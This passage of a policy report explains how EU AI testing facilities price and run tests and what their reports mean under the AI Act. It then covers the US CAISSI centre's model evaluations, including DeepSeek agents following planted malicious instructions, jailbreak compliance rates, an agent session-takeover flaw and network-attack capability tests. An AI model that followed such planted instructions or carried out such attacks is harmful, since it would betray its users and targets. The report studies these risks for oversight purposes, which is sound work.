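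HUmani could then run the tool in a working emergency department without showing nurses its rankings, so patients would receive their usual care. The hospital's IT staff would find out whether the tool handles real abbreviations, missing entries and busy periods. If nurses acted on the rankings, the trial would affect patients and would probably become a clinical study, which requires much more preparation.

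Under the Portuguese call, companies are due to receive an evaluation report after the service, and the triage company would want one too. The report might show that most of the tool's mistakes involved elderly patients with vague symptoms, and the company could then retrain the tool on more such cases. The report is not a certificate, and the company is free to ignore it.

When the work is finished, the provider and the company each fill in an evaluation form, and the provider certifies how much state aid the company received. TEF-Health sends summaries of its services to the Commission and the national funders. The call does not require anyone to publish the test results.

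### The price and the discount

EU law generally forbids governments from giving companies subsidies that could distort competition. The TEFs' partners receive public money, so they could undercut private test laboratories or give their customers an unfair advantage. To avoid this, the partners pass the aid on to small and medium-sized companies under rules that allow such companies limited support, and charge larger companies the full list price.

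Each provider has a price list that shows what a service is worth. The aid a company receives is the difference between that value and what it pays:

state aid = list price − price paid

Most TEF-Health discounts rely on the de minimis rule, which treats aid as too small to distort competition if a company receives no more than €300,000 over three years. According to TEF-Health's Belgian brochure, this limit applies per country. TEF-Health's Portuguese call also offered aid under a separate exemption for innovation in small and medium-sized companies, with a limit of €220,000.

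In May 2026, CETIC's list price for testing an AI model was €1,144 a day, and eligible companies paid €858. HUmani charged up to €83 an hour for the hospital evaluation, or up to €64 with the discount. With both discounts, ten days from CETIC and 40 hours from HUmani at its highest rate would cost the triage company about a quarter less than the list price.

| Service | List price | Price paid | State aid |
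|---|---|---|---|
| CETIC, 10 days | €11,440 | €8,580 | €2,860 |
| HUmani, 40 hours | €3,320 | €2,560 | €760 |
| **Total** | **€14,760** | **€11,140** | **€3,620** |

The aid uses 1.2% of the €300,000 limit, so the company could buy the same package more than 80 times before reaching the limit, unless it had already received a lot of other aid, such as a regional grant for new companies.

The discount depends heavily on the provider. VITO, a Flemish research organisation, lists AI evaluation at €175 an hour but charges eligible companies between €0 and €100. The triage company would pay at most €8,000 for 80 hours of work listed at €14,000. That is less than it would pay CETIC for ten days, even though VITO's list price is higher. Health Data Hub's services were free in its 2026 call.

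The Commission originally said that small and medium-sized companies would not have to pay. A company that pays a small fee is more likely to have a serious product and to prepare properly. But €11,140 may be a lot for a start-up with no sales, which also has to pay its own staff during the test.

Prices for other services vary even more. A day in a simulated operating room in Lyon costs about as much as two days with CETIC, and a full usability evaluation of a surgical device there costs €22,000 to €44,000. Offers can be hard to compare because the list in TEF-Health's main call often omits whether a price is per hour, per day or for the whole job.

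### What companies have tested

The facilities publish success stories about their customers. These describe the products well but usually say much less about the results.

#### A camera that tracks breathing

Bee Medic supplies equipment to mental health professionals. It had developed an AI model that tracks a patient's breathing with a camera, so that therapists can use the information in treatment. The company wanted to know whether the model still worked when patients moved freely.

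Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, a TEF-Health partner, compared how well several models tracked people's breathing when they sat still and when they moved a lot. This was a sensible test because movement is the most obvious thing that could interfere with camera-based tracking. TEF-Health's *Breathing tracking model evaluation* says the researchers wanted to measure the models' maximum performance in a real-world setting. A therapist would also need to know how the models usually perform and how badly they can fail.

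TEF-Health does not publish the number of participants, the size of the errors or how Bee Medic's model compared with the others. It quotes Bee Medic as saying the study gave the company "full confidence in our technology", but does not mention any change to the product.

#### A system that measures trees

AgroWizard, a Dutch start-up, uses cameras and AI to measure the stems of young trees and map where they stand, which nursery workers usually do by hand. The company tested its system at a tree nursery in Udenhout. It worked with agrifoodTEF through Wageningen University, which helped assess ethical aspects.

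The summary in agrifoodTEF's *Success Stories* reports a speed of up to 10,000 trees an hour, far faster than manual measurement, but does not make clear whether Wageningen or the company measured this. It also mentions no changes to the system and gives no margin of error for the stem measurements. A nursery that sells trees by stem size would care about accuracy at least as much as speed.

Accounts of a larger machine, the Farming GT weeding robot, have a similar weakness. Josephinum Research led trials of the robot on several farms. Interreg Central Europe's *Successful tests for an AI-driven robot for organic agriculture* says it can cover up to ten hectares a day. That figure is useful to a farmer, but it does not measure how many weeds the robot misses or how many crop plants it damages. The article also wrongly credits the TEF network with developing the robot.

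#### A bicycle that maps cycle paths

The Belgian city of Mechelen wanted to make cycling safer and find out which paths needed repair, so it invited companies to test their products through CitCom.ai. One of them, XenomatiX, used a system called XenoBike, which combines a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

XenomatiX mapped more than 50 kilometres of cycle paths. According to Futurium's *Rethinking AI for Cities through CitCom.ai*, the city can use the data to decide where to carry out maintenance first. The mapping shows that the system can collect data on real streets, but the article does not report how many defects the system missed, how often it detected damage that was not there, or whether XenomatiX changed anything afterwards. The city could have checked the system's accuracy by asking an inspector to examine a few kilometres independently.

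A reader asked in the comments how the organisers had designed the validation and whether they had involved citizens. Thomas De Meester of imec, a research organisation that takes part in CitCom.ai, replied that testing often shows whether a product is suitable and which risks remain, but he did not describe how the Mechelen test had worked.

#### Missing results

CETIC reviewed software that a hospital in Namur had developed to predict urinary tract infections. It examined how the hospital prepared its data, evaluated the model and planned to run it. TEF-Health's *Accelerating Urinary Tract Infection Prediction with AI* reports that CETIC recommended improving data exchange and the reliability of the predictions, but does not report how accurate the software was or whether the hospital followed the advice.

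LNE helped Median Technologies, a French company whose software analyses medical images for signs of cancer. LNE first reviewed the company's documents and quality management, then tested the software on validated datasets. EBRAINS's *Service Provider’s Pitches #1* describes both steps but gives no accuracy figures.

Companies understandably want to keep results private, because they bring unfinished products to a TEF to find faults. Fewer would come if competitors and customers could read about every failure. But the facilities could publish their test methods and the number of cases without revealing a company's score. They could also publish results once a product goes on sale, if the company agreed to this in its contract.

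For now, a hospital that wants to buy the triage tool has to ask the company for the report. The company can refuse, or show the hospital only the parts that make the tool look good.

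## What the facilities have delivered, and what their tests count for in law

TEF-Health publishes more about its results than the other three facilities do. Its online platform keeps a running count of its work, and on 20 August 2026 TEF-Health's *Impact* page showed these figures:

| What TEF-Health counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Services in the public catalogue | 346 |
| Institutions that provide them | 35 |
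| Contracted service provisions | 158 |
| Organisations served | 100 |
| Small and medium-sized companies, among the 98 organisations of known size | 95% |
| Average gain in technology readiness level per provision | 0.9 |
| Provisions that crossed a national border | 23 |

A provision is one piece of work for one customer, and it counts from the signing of the contract, so some of the 158 may be unfinished. If each contract covers one service, at least 188 of the 346 services in the catalogue have never had a customer. Only about one provision in seven crossed a border, although access to sites in other countries is a main reason for having European networks.

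According to the page, 73 organisations have also asked for support, fewer than the 100 served. The lower number may cover only requests made through the platform, and other customers may have gone directly to a hospital or laboratory they already knew.

### What a gain of 0.9 levels can show

A gain of 0.9 means products moved up almost one readiness level on average, for example from a simulated emergency department to a working one. Companies assess their own level when they apply, so the starting point is partly subjective.

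The figure shows that products advanced while their developers were working with TEF-Health, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how far they would have advanced anyway. A start-up about to test its product in a hospital is usually also hiring engineers, raising money and fixing faults. If similar companies without TEF-Health's help gained 0.7 levels over the same period, the facility's contribution would be 0.2.

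The way TEF-Health selects its customers probably raises the figure too. The likely increase in readiness level makes up 20% of an applicant's score, which favours companies that experts already expect to advance.

TEF-Health could get a better estimate fairly cheaply. It scores all applications, and some eligible companies find no provider with available staff. A year later, it could ask those companies what level their products had reached and compare the results with those of customers that had similar scores. The comparison would be imperfect because providers choose whom they work with, but it would be much more informative than an average for customers alone.

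### A rough cost per test

TEF-Health has a total budget of about €60 million for 2023 to 2027. Dividing this by the number of provisions gives:

€60,000,000 ÷ 158 ≈ €380,000

This includes money for the remaining 16 months. If the facility spent at an even rate, it had used about €44 million by late August 2026, or about €278,000 per provision. The EU's half of that is €139,000.

Even the lower figure greatly overstates the cost of a test. The budget also paid for equipment, software, datasets and the staff who built the network before it had many customers. Much of this will still be usable after 2027. The triage company's package of two provisions from CETIC and HUmani has a list price of €14,760, which is probably closer to the cost of one more job of this kind.

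The average is still a reasonable measure of what the facility has cost so far per provision. It will fall slowly as more customers come. If TEF-Health doubled its total to 316 provisions by the end of 2027, the whole budget would come to about €190,000 per provision.

### The other three facilities

agrifoodTEF had delivered 50 services to small and medium-sized companies when it published *European agritech companies harness the power of artificial farming for business*, some time after September 2024. The European Commission's *Digital success stories AI testing and experimentation facilities agrifoodTEF* gives a similar number but describes the services as "already being delivered", so some may have been unfinished.

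The catalogue has since grown from just over 200 services to 300, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus businesses urged to explore 300 digital services for agriculture* (2026), with at least 80% public funding for small and medium-sized companies. At that rate, such a company would pay at most €2,952 for a package with the same list price as the triage company's. However, TEF-Health's figures suggest that a longer catalogue does not prove greater demand.

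AI-MATTERS seems to have started slowly, at least at some sites. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *X-TEF* (2025) describes the four facilities' annual meeting in Milan, held 33 months after the grants began, and mentions the institute's first services for AI-MATTERS, in areas such as process optimisation and predictive analysis. Other AI-MATTERS partners may have had customers earlier. CitCom.ai does not appear to publish a total for its completed tests.

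Success stories do not fill these gaps. Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* reports that people measure a few hundred trees an hour by hand, far fewer than AgroWizard's system. This shows the product's benefit, but not what it gained from agrifoodTEF. The article does describe one contribution from the facility, a structured discussion of ethical, legal and social questions with 25 people from industry, research and policy.

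### What the official evaluators found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, criticised the slow start of the EU's AI infrastructure in its 2024 special report *EU Artificial intelligence ambition*. The TEFs launched only in 2023, five years after the Commission's first plan for AI. The audit took place when the facilities had barely opened, so its criticism is now mainly of historical interest.

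According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025), the TEFs had supported 311 users by the end of 2024. Of these, 53 (17%) were small or medium-sized companies, compared with 95% at TEF-Health in 2026. The two percentages probably measure different things, because "users" may include researchers and others who never signed a contract.

The Commission has three targets that involve the TEFs.

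| Target | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| €180 million of joint investment in the TEFs by 2027 | €189.7 million |
| 1,600 users of the TEFs, European data spaces and libraries of algorithms by 2030 | 311 TEF users |
| 100 cases in which an organisation decides to use AI in its products, processes or services by 2030 | No data |

The Commission had met only its investment target. Of the targets, the third would best measure whether the tests were useful, and Commission staff marked it as on track even though they had no data for it.

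The evaluators had little data. Organisations that receive Digital Europe money are not formally required to track what happens to their users, and data protection rules limit what the Commission can collect. It was also too early in 2024 to measure economic effects. The Commission could partly address this in future grants by requiring facilities to check whether each product is on sale a year after its test.

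The evaluators estimated that users of the EU's regional advice centres valued the help they received at between €8,000 and €15,300 per organisation. They made no such estimate for the TEFs. A hospital trial takes more work than most of the advice centres' services, so it may well be worth more to a company, but nobody has measured this.

The Commission relied partly on a study by two consultancies, Technopolis Group and Ramboll. *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of the TEFs, the EU's supercomputers and its pilot lines for computer chips. The consultants found that the TEFs struggled to set prices small companies could afford. Overheads differ from site to site, and state aid rules affect the final price, especially when a customer comes from another country. This may help explain why TEF-Health provided so few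 services across borders. The consultants recommend incentives for small companies and vouchers for using facilities abroad.

The case study is weak evidence of the TEFs' results. It gives no output figures for them, and it lists their recognised value to small companies among its assumptions. The researchers interviewed the organisations that run the infrastructure, but the case study mentions no interviews with TEF customers. Its only example of a TEF test, LNE's work for Median Technologies, comes from a success story that TEF-Health wrote. The Commission's evaluation uses the same example and adds that LNE found gaps in Median's documentation, which helped the company move towards certification.

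### Money after 2027

The Commission's last Digital Europe work programme, for 2025 to 2027, funds the upgrade of the facilities to test generative AI under a topic called "Testing GenAI4EU", which the Commission has since amended. The upgrade does not settle who will pay for the facilities after December 2027.

The Commission wants to replace Digital Europe with a much larger European Competitiveness Fund, which would be part of the EU budget from 2028. The Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025) says one of the fund's four areas would cover digital technology from research to large-scale use, but mentions no separate budget for the TEFs. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the fund, so the facilities cannot plan on it yet. *Study on the EU's critical digital capacities deployment beyond 2027* (Izsak, Simmonds and colleagues, 2026) gives the Commission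 four non-binding options for investing in digital technology, including one built around the Commission's plans for AI.

The other half of the money may be harder to find. The Commission acknowledges that public administrations, universities and small companies struggle to raise it. Many TEF partners are universities or public hospitals. The Netherlands, Denmark and Austria have set up schemes to top up Digital Europe grants, but many countries have none. TEF-Health's Portuguese partners combine their Digital Europe grants with money from the EU's recovery fund, but new projects can no longer do this.

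The facilities know about the problem. Participants in Milan called for better coordination of EU and national funds, and long-term sustainability was again on the agenda for the meeting the four TEFs arranged in Brussels for 18 November 2026, according to CoordinaTEF's *xTEF "From Testing to Market"*. The grants end 13 months after that date.

Some discounts on testing will end when the grants do. Inria, a French research institute that takes part in agrifoodTEF, offers small companies special prices only during the project, from 2023 to 2027. The high-risk rules will apply to the triage company's tool from 2 December 2027, four weeks before the grants that make testing cheaper run out. Companies that wait to test until the law requires it may therefore have to pay the full price.

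### What a TEF report is worth in law

The AI Act gives a TEF report no special status. Recital 145 says the TEFs should help implement the Act, in particular by giving technical and scientific support to providers and notified bodies, but it does not allow them to certify anything.

| | Who asks for it | What follows from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| TEF test | The developer | The developer has evidence it can use |
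| Notified body's assessment | The developer, where the law requires it | The developer receives a certificate it needs for sale |
| Regulatory sandbox | The developer, with the authority's agreement | Authorities and notified bodies must take the report into account |
| Test by an Article 84 structure | An authority | The authority has evidence for its own decision |

A TEF report can still help the triage company comply. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company must test its tool before sale against measures and limits it has set in advance, and keep signed and dated test reports in its technical documentation. CETIC's comparison with experienced nurses could be one of these tests if the company had set a limit before seeing the result, for example that the tool may rank no more than 4% of urgent patients too low.

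The data that a TEF provides can also have a small legal effect. Under Article 42 of the Act, a system is presumed to meet one of the requirements on data if its developer has trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where customers will use it. A tool for Belgian hospitals could benefit if the company both trained and tested it on records from Belgian emergency departments. The presumption does not cover the tool's accuracy or human oversight.

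A bad report can count against the company. If CETIC finds that the tool often misjudges elderly patients, the company can keep the report from its customers, but after a serious incident it could hardly tell the authorities that it had not known about the problem.

#### Notified bodies

If the triage tool is also a medical device and needs a certificate from a notified body, that body can read the TEF report but must reach its own conclusion. The AI Act also forbids the body to offer consultancy that could conflict with its duty to stay independent, so an organisation that helped the company improve the tool through a TEF could not then simply approve it.

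The law does not require a TEF test, but if the tool only ranks patients, the test may be the only outside check on it before it goes on sale, which makes the test report more valuable to a hospital.

#### Regulatory sandboxes

Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act set out how regulatory sandboxes work. For a limited time before a system goes on sale, the authority advises the developer on the law and supervises the tests in the plan they have agreed. It can stop the tests if it finds a significant risk that cannot be reduced. Small and medium-sized companies normally take part free of charge.

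The sandbox offers the triage company two things that a TEF contract cannot. First, if the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act during the tests, though the company remains liable for any harm to patients. Second, the company receives an exit report afterwards and can ask for written proof of what it did successfully. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents positively into account, which should speed up a later assessment. But the exit report is not a certificate either, and the tool must still meet all the requirements.

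The authority also learns from a sandbox, because it sees how the rules work on a real product. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole AI Act as a space for this kind of experiment and learning, and argues that this makes its rules less stable.

Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for this from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. This leaves four months before the high-risk rules apply to the triage tool, and an authority can take up to three months to decide on an application. If Belgium's sandbox opened on the last permitted day and the company applied at once, it might not get a decision until early November. The company could still join later, but it could not sell a new tool in the meantime unless the tool already met the requirements.

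The best route for a developer that wants its TEF test to carry legal weight is to use the TEF together with a sandbox. Article 58 says authorities should direct sandbox participants to TEFs where relevant. CETIC could then run the comparison as part of the agreed plan, and the authority could include the results in its exit report.

If nurses at HUmani's hospitals acted on the tool's rankings in a live trial outside a sandbox, Article 60 would require the company to submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority did not respond within 30 days, the plan would count as approved, unless national law rules this out. The trial could last up to six months, with a possible extension of up to six more. The TEF can help the company prepare the plan, but the company would still need the authority's approval.

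#### Testing for the authorities

The AI Act also provides for testing on behalf of the authorities that police the market. It requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", as set out in the European Commission's *Article 84*. These structures perform the tasks that the EU's general law on market surveillance gives to testing facilities, which include testing products when an authority asks and developing new methods of analysis. They must also give independent technical or scientific advice to the AI Board, the Commission and the national authorities. Their purpose is to support enforcement and strengthen the member states' capacities, according to recital 152, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*.

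Suppose a Belgian authority receives complaints in 2028 that the triage tool ranks elderly patients too low, and it has nobody who can test a language model. It could ask one of these structures to run the tool on new cases, chosen without the triage company's input. The authority could then order the company to correct the tool or take it off the market. A good TEF report from the previous year would be part of the company's defence, but the authority could give more weight to the newer test.

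The Commission does not appear to have designated any such structure yet. The duty to do so applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*, which sets no separate deadline for the first designation. The delay matters little while the high-risk rules are not in force, but after December 2027, small countries in particular could find it hard to investigate a complicated product without this help.

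The TEFs have the equipment and some of the expertise for the job, and Article 84 does not exclude them. But a TEF earns money from developers and helps them improve their products. If CETIC tested the triage tool for the authority after testing it for the company, it would be checking its own earlier work. The Commission could avoid this by requiring a different organisation to do the second test.

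#### What the triage company could claim

Suppose the company's test goes well. CETIC runs the tool on 2,000 past urgent cases, and the tool ranks 60 of them (3%) too low. The tool then runs for a month in one of HUmani's emergency departments, without affecting patients' care, and it works with the hospital's software.

The company could put both results in its brochure if it named the version of the tool, described the cases and had the right under its contracts to use the providers' names. It could say that independent specialists carried out the tests. It could also give the report to investors, a hospital considering buying the tool, or a notified body.

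The company could not say that the EU had approved the tool, because the EU helps pay for the facility but does not judge the products. It also could not use the report alone to claim that the tool complied with the AI Act, or to apply the CE marking, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. To do either, it would have to complete the full conformity assessment, which also covers matters that neither CETIC nor HUmani examined, such as the company's quality management.

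The company should also be careful about claiming that the tool is safe in other hospitals. Nurses elsewhere may write their notes in another language or use different abbreviations, and a children's hospital sees very different patients.

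## The United States: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The United States tests advanced AI models through a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The centre is not a regulator. It has had three names:

- US AI Safety Institute, from 2023;
- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025;
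- Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since autumn 2026.

### From safety to standards

President Joe Biden's administration announced the institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a machine-written wiki page, the institute began with a budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 members, including the main AI companies. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

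President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because NIST can study and evaluate technology under its general legal authority. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new list of tasks.

The centre stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary agreements and its work on evaluations and guidelines. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed this on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

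That is a fair description of how the centre works, but its subject has become narrower. The institute's remit covered risks to public safety and individual rights as well as national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, puts the emphasis on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A recruitment tool that ranks women too low would not be an obvious subject for the centre today. Several of its tasks concern competition with other countries:

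- comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries;
- looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments";
- helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

The centre belongs to the same international network as the EU AI Office, but it has instructions to resist the kind of regulation the Office enforces.

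The second renaming changed much less. The tasks on the current page closely match those in the Commerce Department's 2025 announcement, as reproduced by SSTI, an American innovation policy organisation, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name probably follows from an executive order, reported in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), directing the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

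### The centre's position in late 2026

No law specifically establishes the centre, so a commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or close it. On 25 June 2026, the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would establish the centre in law and authorise funding. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

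The centre has no permanent director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after he was selected, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The report calls the centre "tiny" and mentions departures but doesn't give the number of staff. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

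The centre may also have become less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, but its authority over the centre's tests, if any, is unclear.

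### Testing by agreement

The centre needs a company's cooperation to test a model before release or to test a version that the public cannot use, and it gets this cooperation through voluntary agreements. It also has agreements with organisations that help it design or use evaluations.

| Partner | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024 | Access to major new models, and joint research |
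| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Testing of their most advanced models |
| OpenMined, a non-profit | 2026 | Joint research and development |
| General Services Administration, which buys for the government | 2026 | Evaluation of models for USAi, a service for federal agencies |
| Scale, a company that supplies AI data and evaluations | First benchmark in October 2026 | Benchmarks such as DualChem, on chemistry risks |

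Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the three newest company agreements to 5 May. NIST lists the agreements with OpenMined and the General Services Administration. Scale's benchmark is meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI continued to work with the centre in 2025, so the 2024 agreements seem to have outlasted the change of government.

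The companies and the centre do not appear to have published the full agreements. When NIST announced the first two, it said they would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That wording does not specify how long before release the testers get a model, whether they see its written reasoning, or whether they can publish what they find without the company's consent.

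Past tests give some idea of the access the institute gets in practice. It and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in October 2024. In a 2026 assessment, they ran American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so the developers must have given at least one of the two bodies access that ordinary customers do not have.

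The centre can also help a company fix a product. In 2025, OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The centre's staff found two security flaws that, combined with a way of misleading the agent, could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

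#### If a company declines

The centre might ask to test the imagined American company's model, which can break into a corporate network, before its release. If the company refused because it wanted to launch the following week, it would break no law and face no fine under the agreement system. In the EU, the Commission could order the company to give access once the model was on the market.

The centre could wait for the release and test the public version like any other customer, but that version's safeguards could hide what the model can do. Even if the model completed the test tasks, the centre could only pass on a warning.

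A company that refuses could still lose business with federal agencies, which are large customers, because the centre's work on USAi brings evaluation into government purchasing. The government also has stronger tools outside the centre. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, which cites Axios, US officials restricted Anthropic's Mythos models because of cybersecurity concerns and later allowed them a limited return. Companies may therefore find it wise to cooperate, even though the agreement is formally voluntary.

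When anyone can download a model's weights, the centre can run the model on its own computers without asking the developer. This has made Chinese models the main subject of its published assessments.

### The 2025 comparison with DeepSeek

The centre published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The White House had asked the centre in its July AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, including whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

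The evaluators compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and others private ones that the centre had built with universities and other agencies. They downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on the centre's servers, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app.

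NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the findings under performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluators also assessed political content.

| Question | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance |
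| Hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
| Jailbreaking | With a common method of evading safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
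| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

In a hijacking, an outsider attacks the user by hiding an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get forbidden help. A company choosing a model for its customer service agents should worry more about hijacking.

The security results are the most useful part of the evaluation for such a company. Small differences in method cannot explain gaps as large as 12 to 1 and 94% to 8%. The comparison of safeguards is still not quite equal, because people reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their developers' services, where additional filters can block requests, while someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets only the model. The American gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, is the fairest comparison, but the 8% figure does not show its result separately.

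The test of political content has a more basic flaw, which is that it measured only how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. It can show that DeepSeek's models are more likely to repeat Chinese propaganda, but not that the American models are politically neutral. To test neutrality, the evaluators would have needed a matching set of questions about misleading claims by the American government and others.

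The finding on cost depends on the models compared and their prices at the time. It has little relevance for a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own hardware, which pays for chips and electricity rather than per token. The growth in downloads is measured from January 2025, when R1 had only just appeared, so a large percentage increase was almost inevitable. Download counts also do not measure how many people use a model.

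Outsiders can use the same weights to repeat the public benchmarks, but not the private ones. Keeping test questions private is sensible, because developers could otherwise train on them. But readers then have to trust the centre, whose mission includes promoting American technology. The press release's emphasis on DeepSeek's shortcomings made that harder.

### The 2026 assessments

The centre's later reports give Chinese models more credit, and the distance to the American ones has shrunk.

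| Model | Released | Assessment published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Spring 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Overall level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Well below the leading American models at cyberattacks, but above GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | The most cyber-capable model with public weights |

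The estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. To estimate such a gap, the centre combines the results of many tasks into one scale. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model scores D points more than another, then:

odds of the stronger model = odds of the weaker model × 10^(D/400)

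For example, if one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance of solving it. The centre then looks for the date when the best American models had the Chinese model's current score.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched GPT-5.2 overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities. The gap was therefore about six months overall and four months in cyber capabilities. UK AISI separately measured the cyber gap for open-weight models at four to seven months, so CAISI's cyber figure does not seem to be an artefact of its own tests.

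The report found that GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security was mixed. The model was potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other open-weight Chinese models the centre had evaluated. However, the tests covered only prompt-based attacks, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can get around its safeguards by other means (NIST, 2026). This favourable comparison is some evidence that the centre reports what it finds even when a Chinese model does well.

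#### How a cyber test works

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests that the centre and the British institute ran together on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

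The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence because every attempt contributes to it. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for attackers. Kimi K3 could therefore attack a small, badly protected company if someone gave it a way in, but the test does not show that it could get past a competent security team.

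The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards but did not need to do so with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This is the right way to compare capability, but it does not show which model is most useful to a criminal. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, so a weaker model that never refuses could be more dangerous in practice.

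#### The latest published evaluation

The centre's most recent model assessment is of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic, quote the centre's finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The centre published its assessment nearly five weeks after GLM-5.3 became available, which was too late to affect the release, although an assessment can still help companies prepare their defences.

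NIST's list of the centre's publications includes at least five assessments since the 2025 renaming, and all five are of Chinese models. American models appear in them only for comparison. The reports on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, date from late 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The centre may well have tested many American models since then, but the public cannot see whether it found problems or whether the developers dealt with them before release.

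The centre has also fallen behind on publishing in general. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. It published its GLM-5.3 assessment the following month, but in November the Associated Press still described it as having stopped publishing its research.

NIST has since listed new guidance under the centre's latest name. One draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Another covers preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. These could be useful to testers everywhere, but they don't include the results for particular models that Congress asked about.

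### The dispute over voluntary testing

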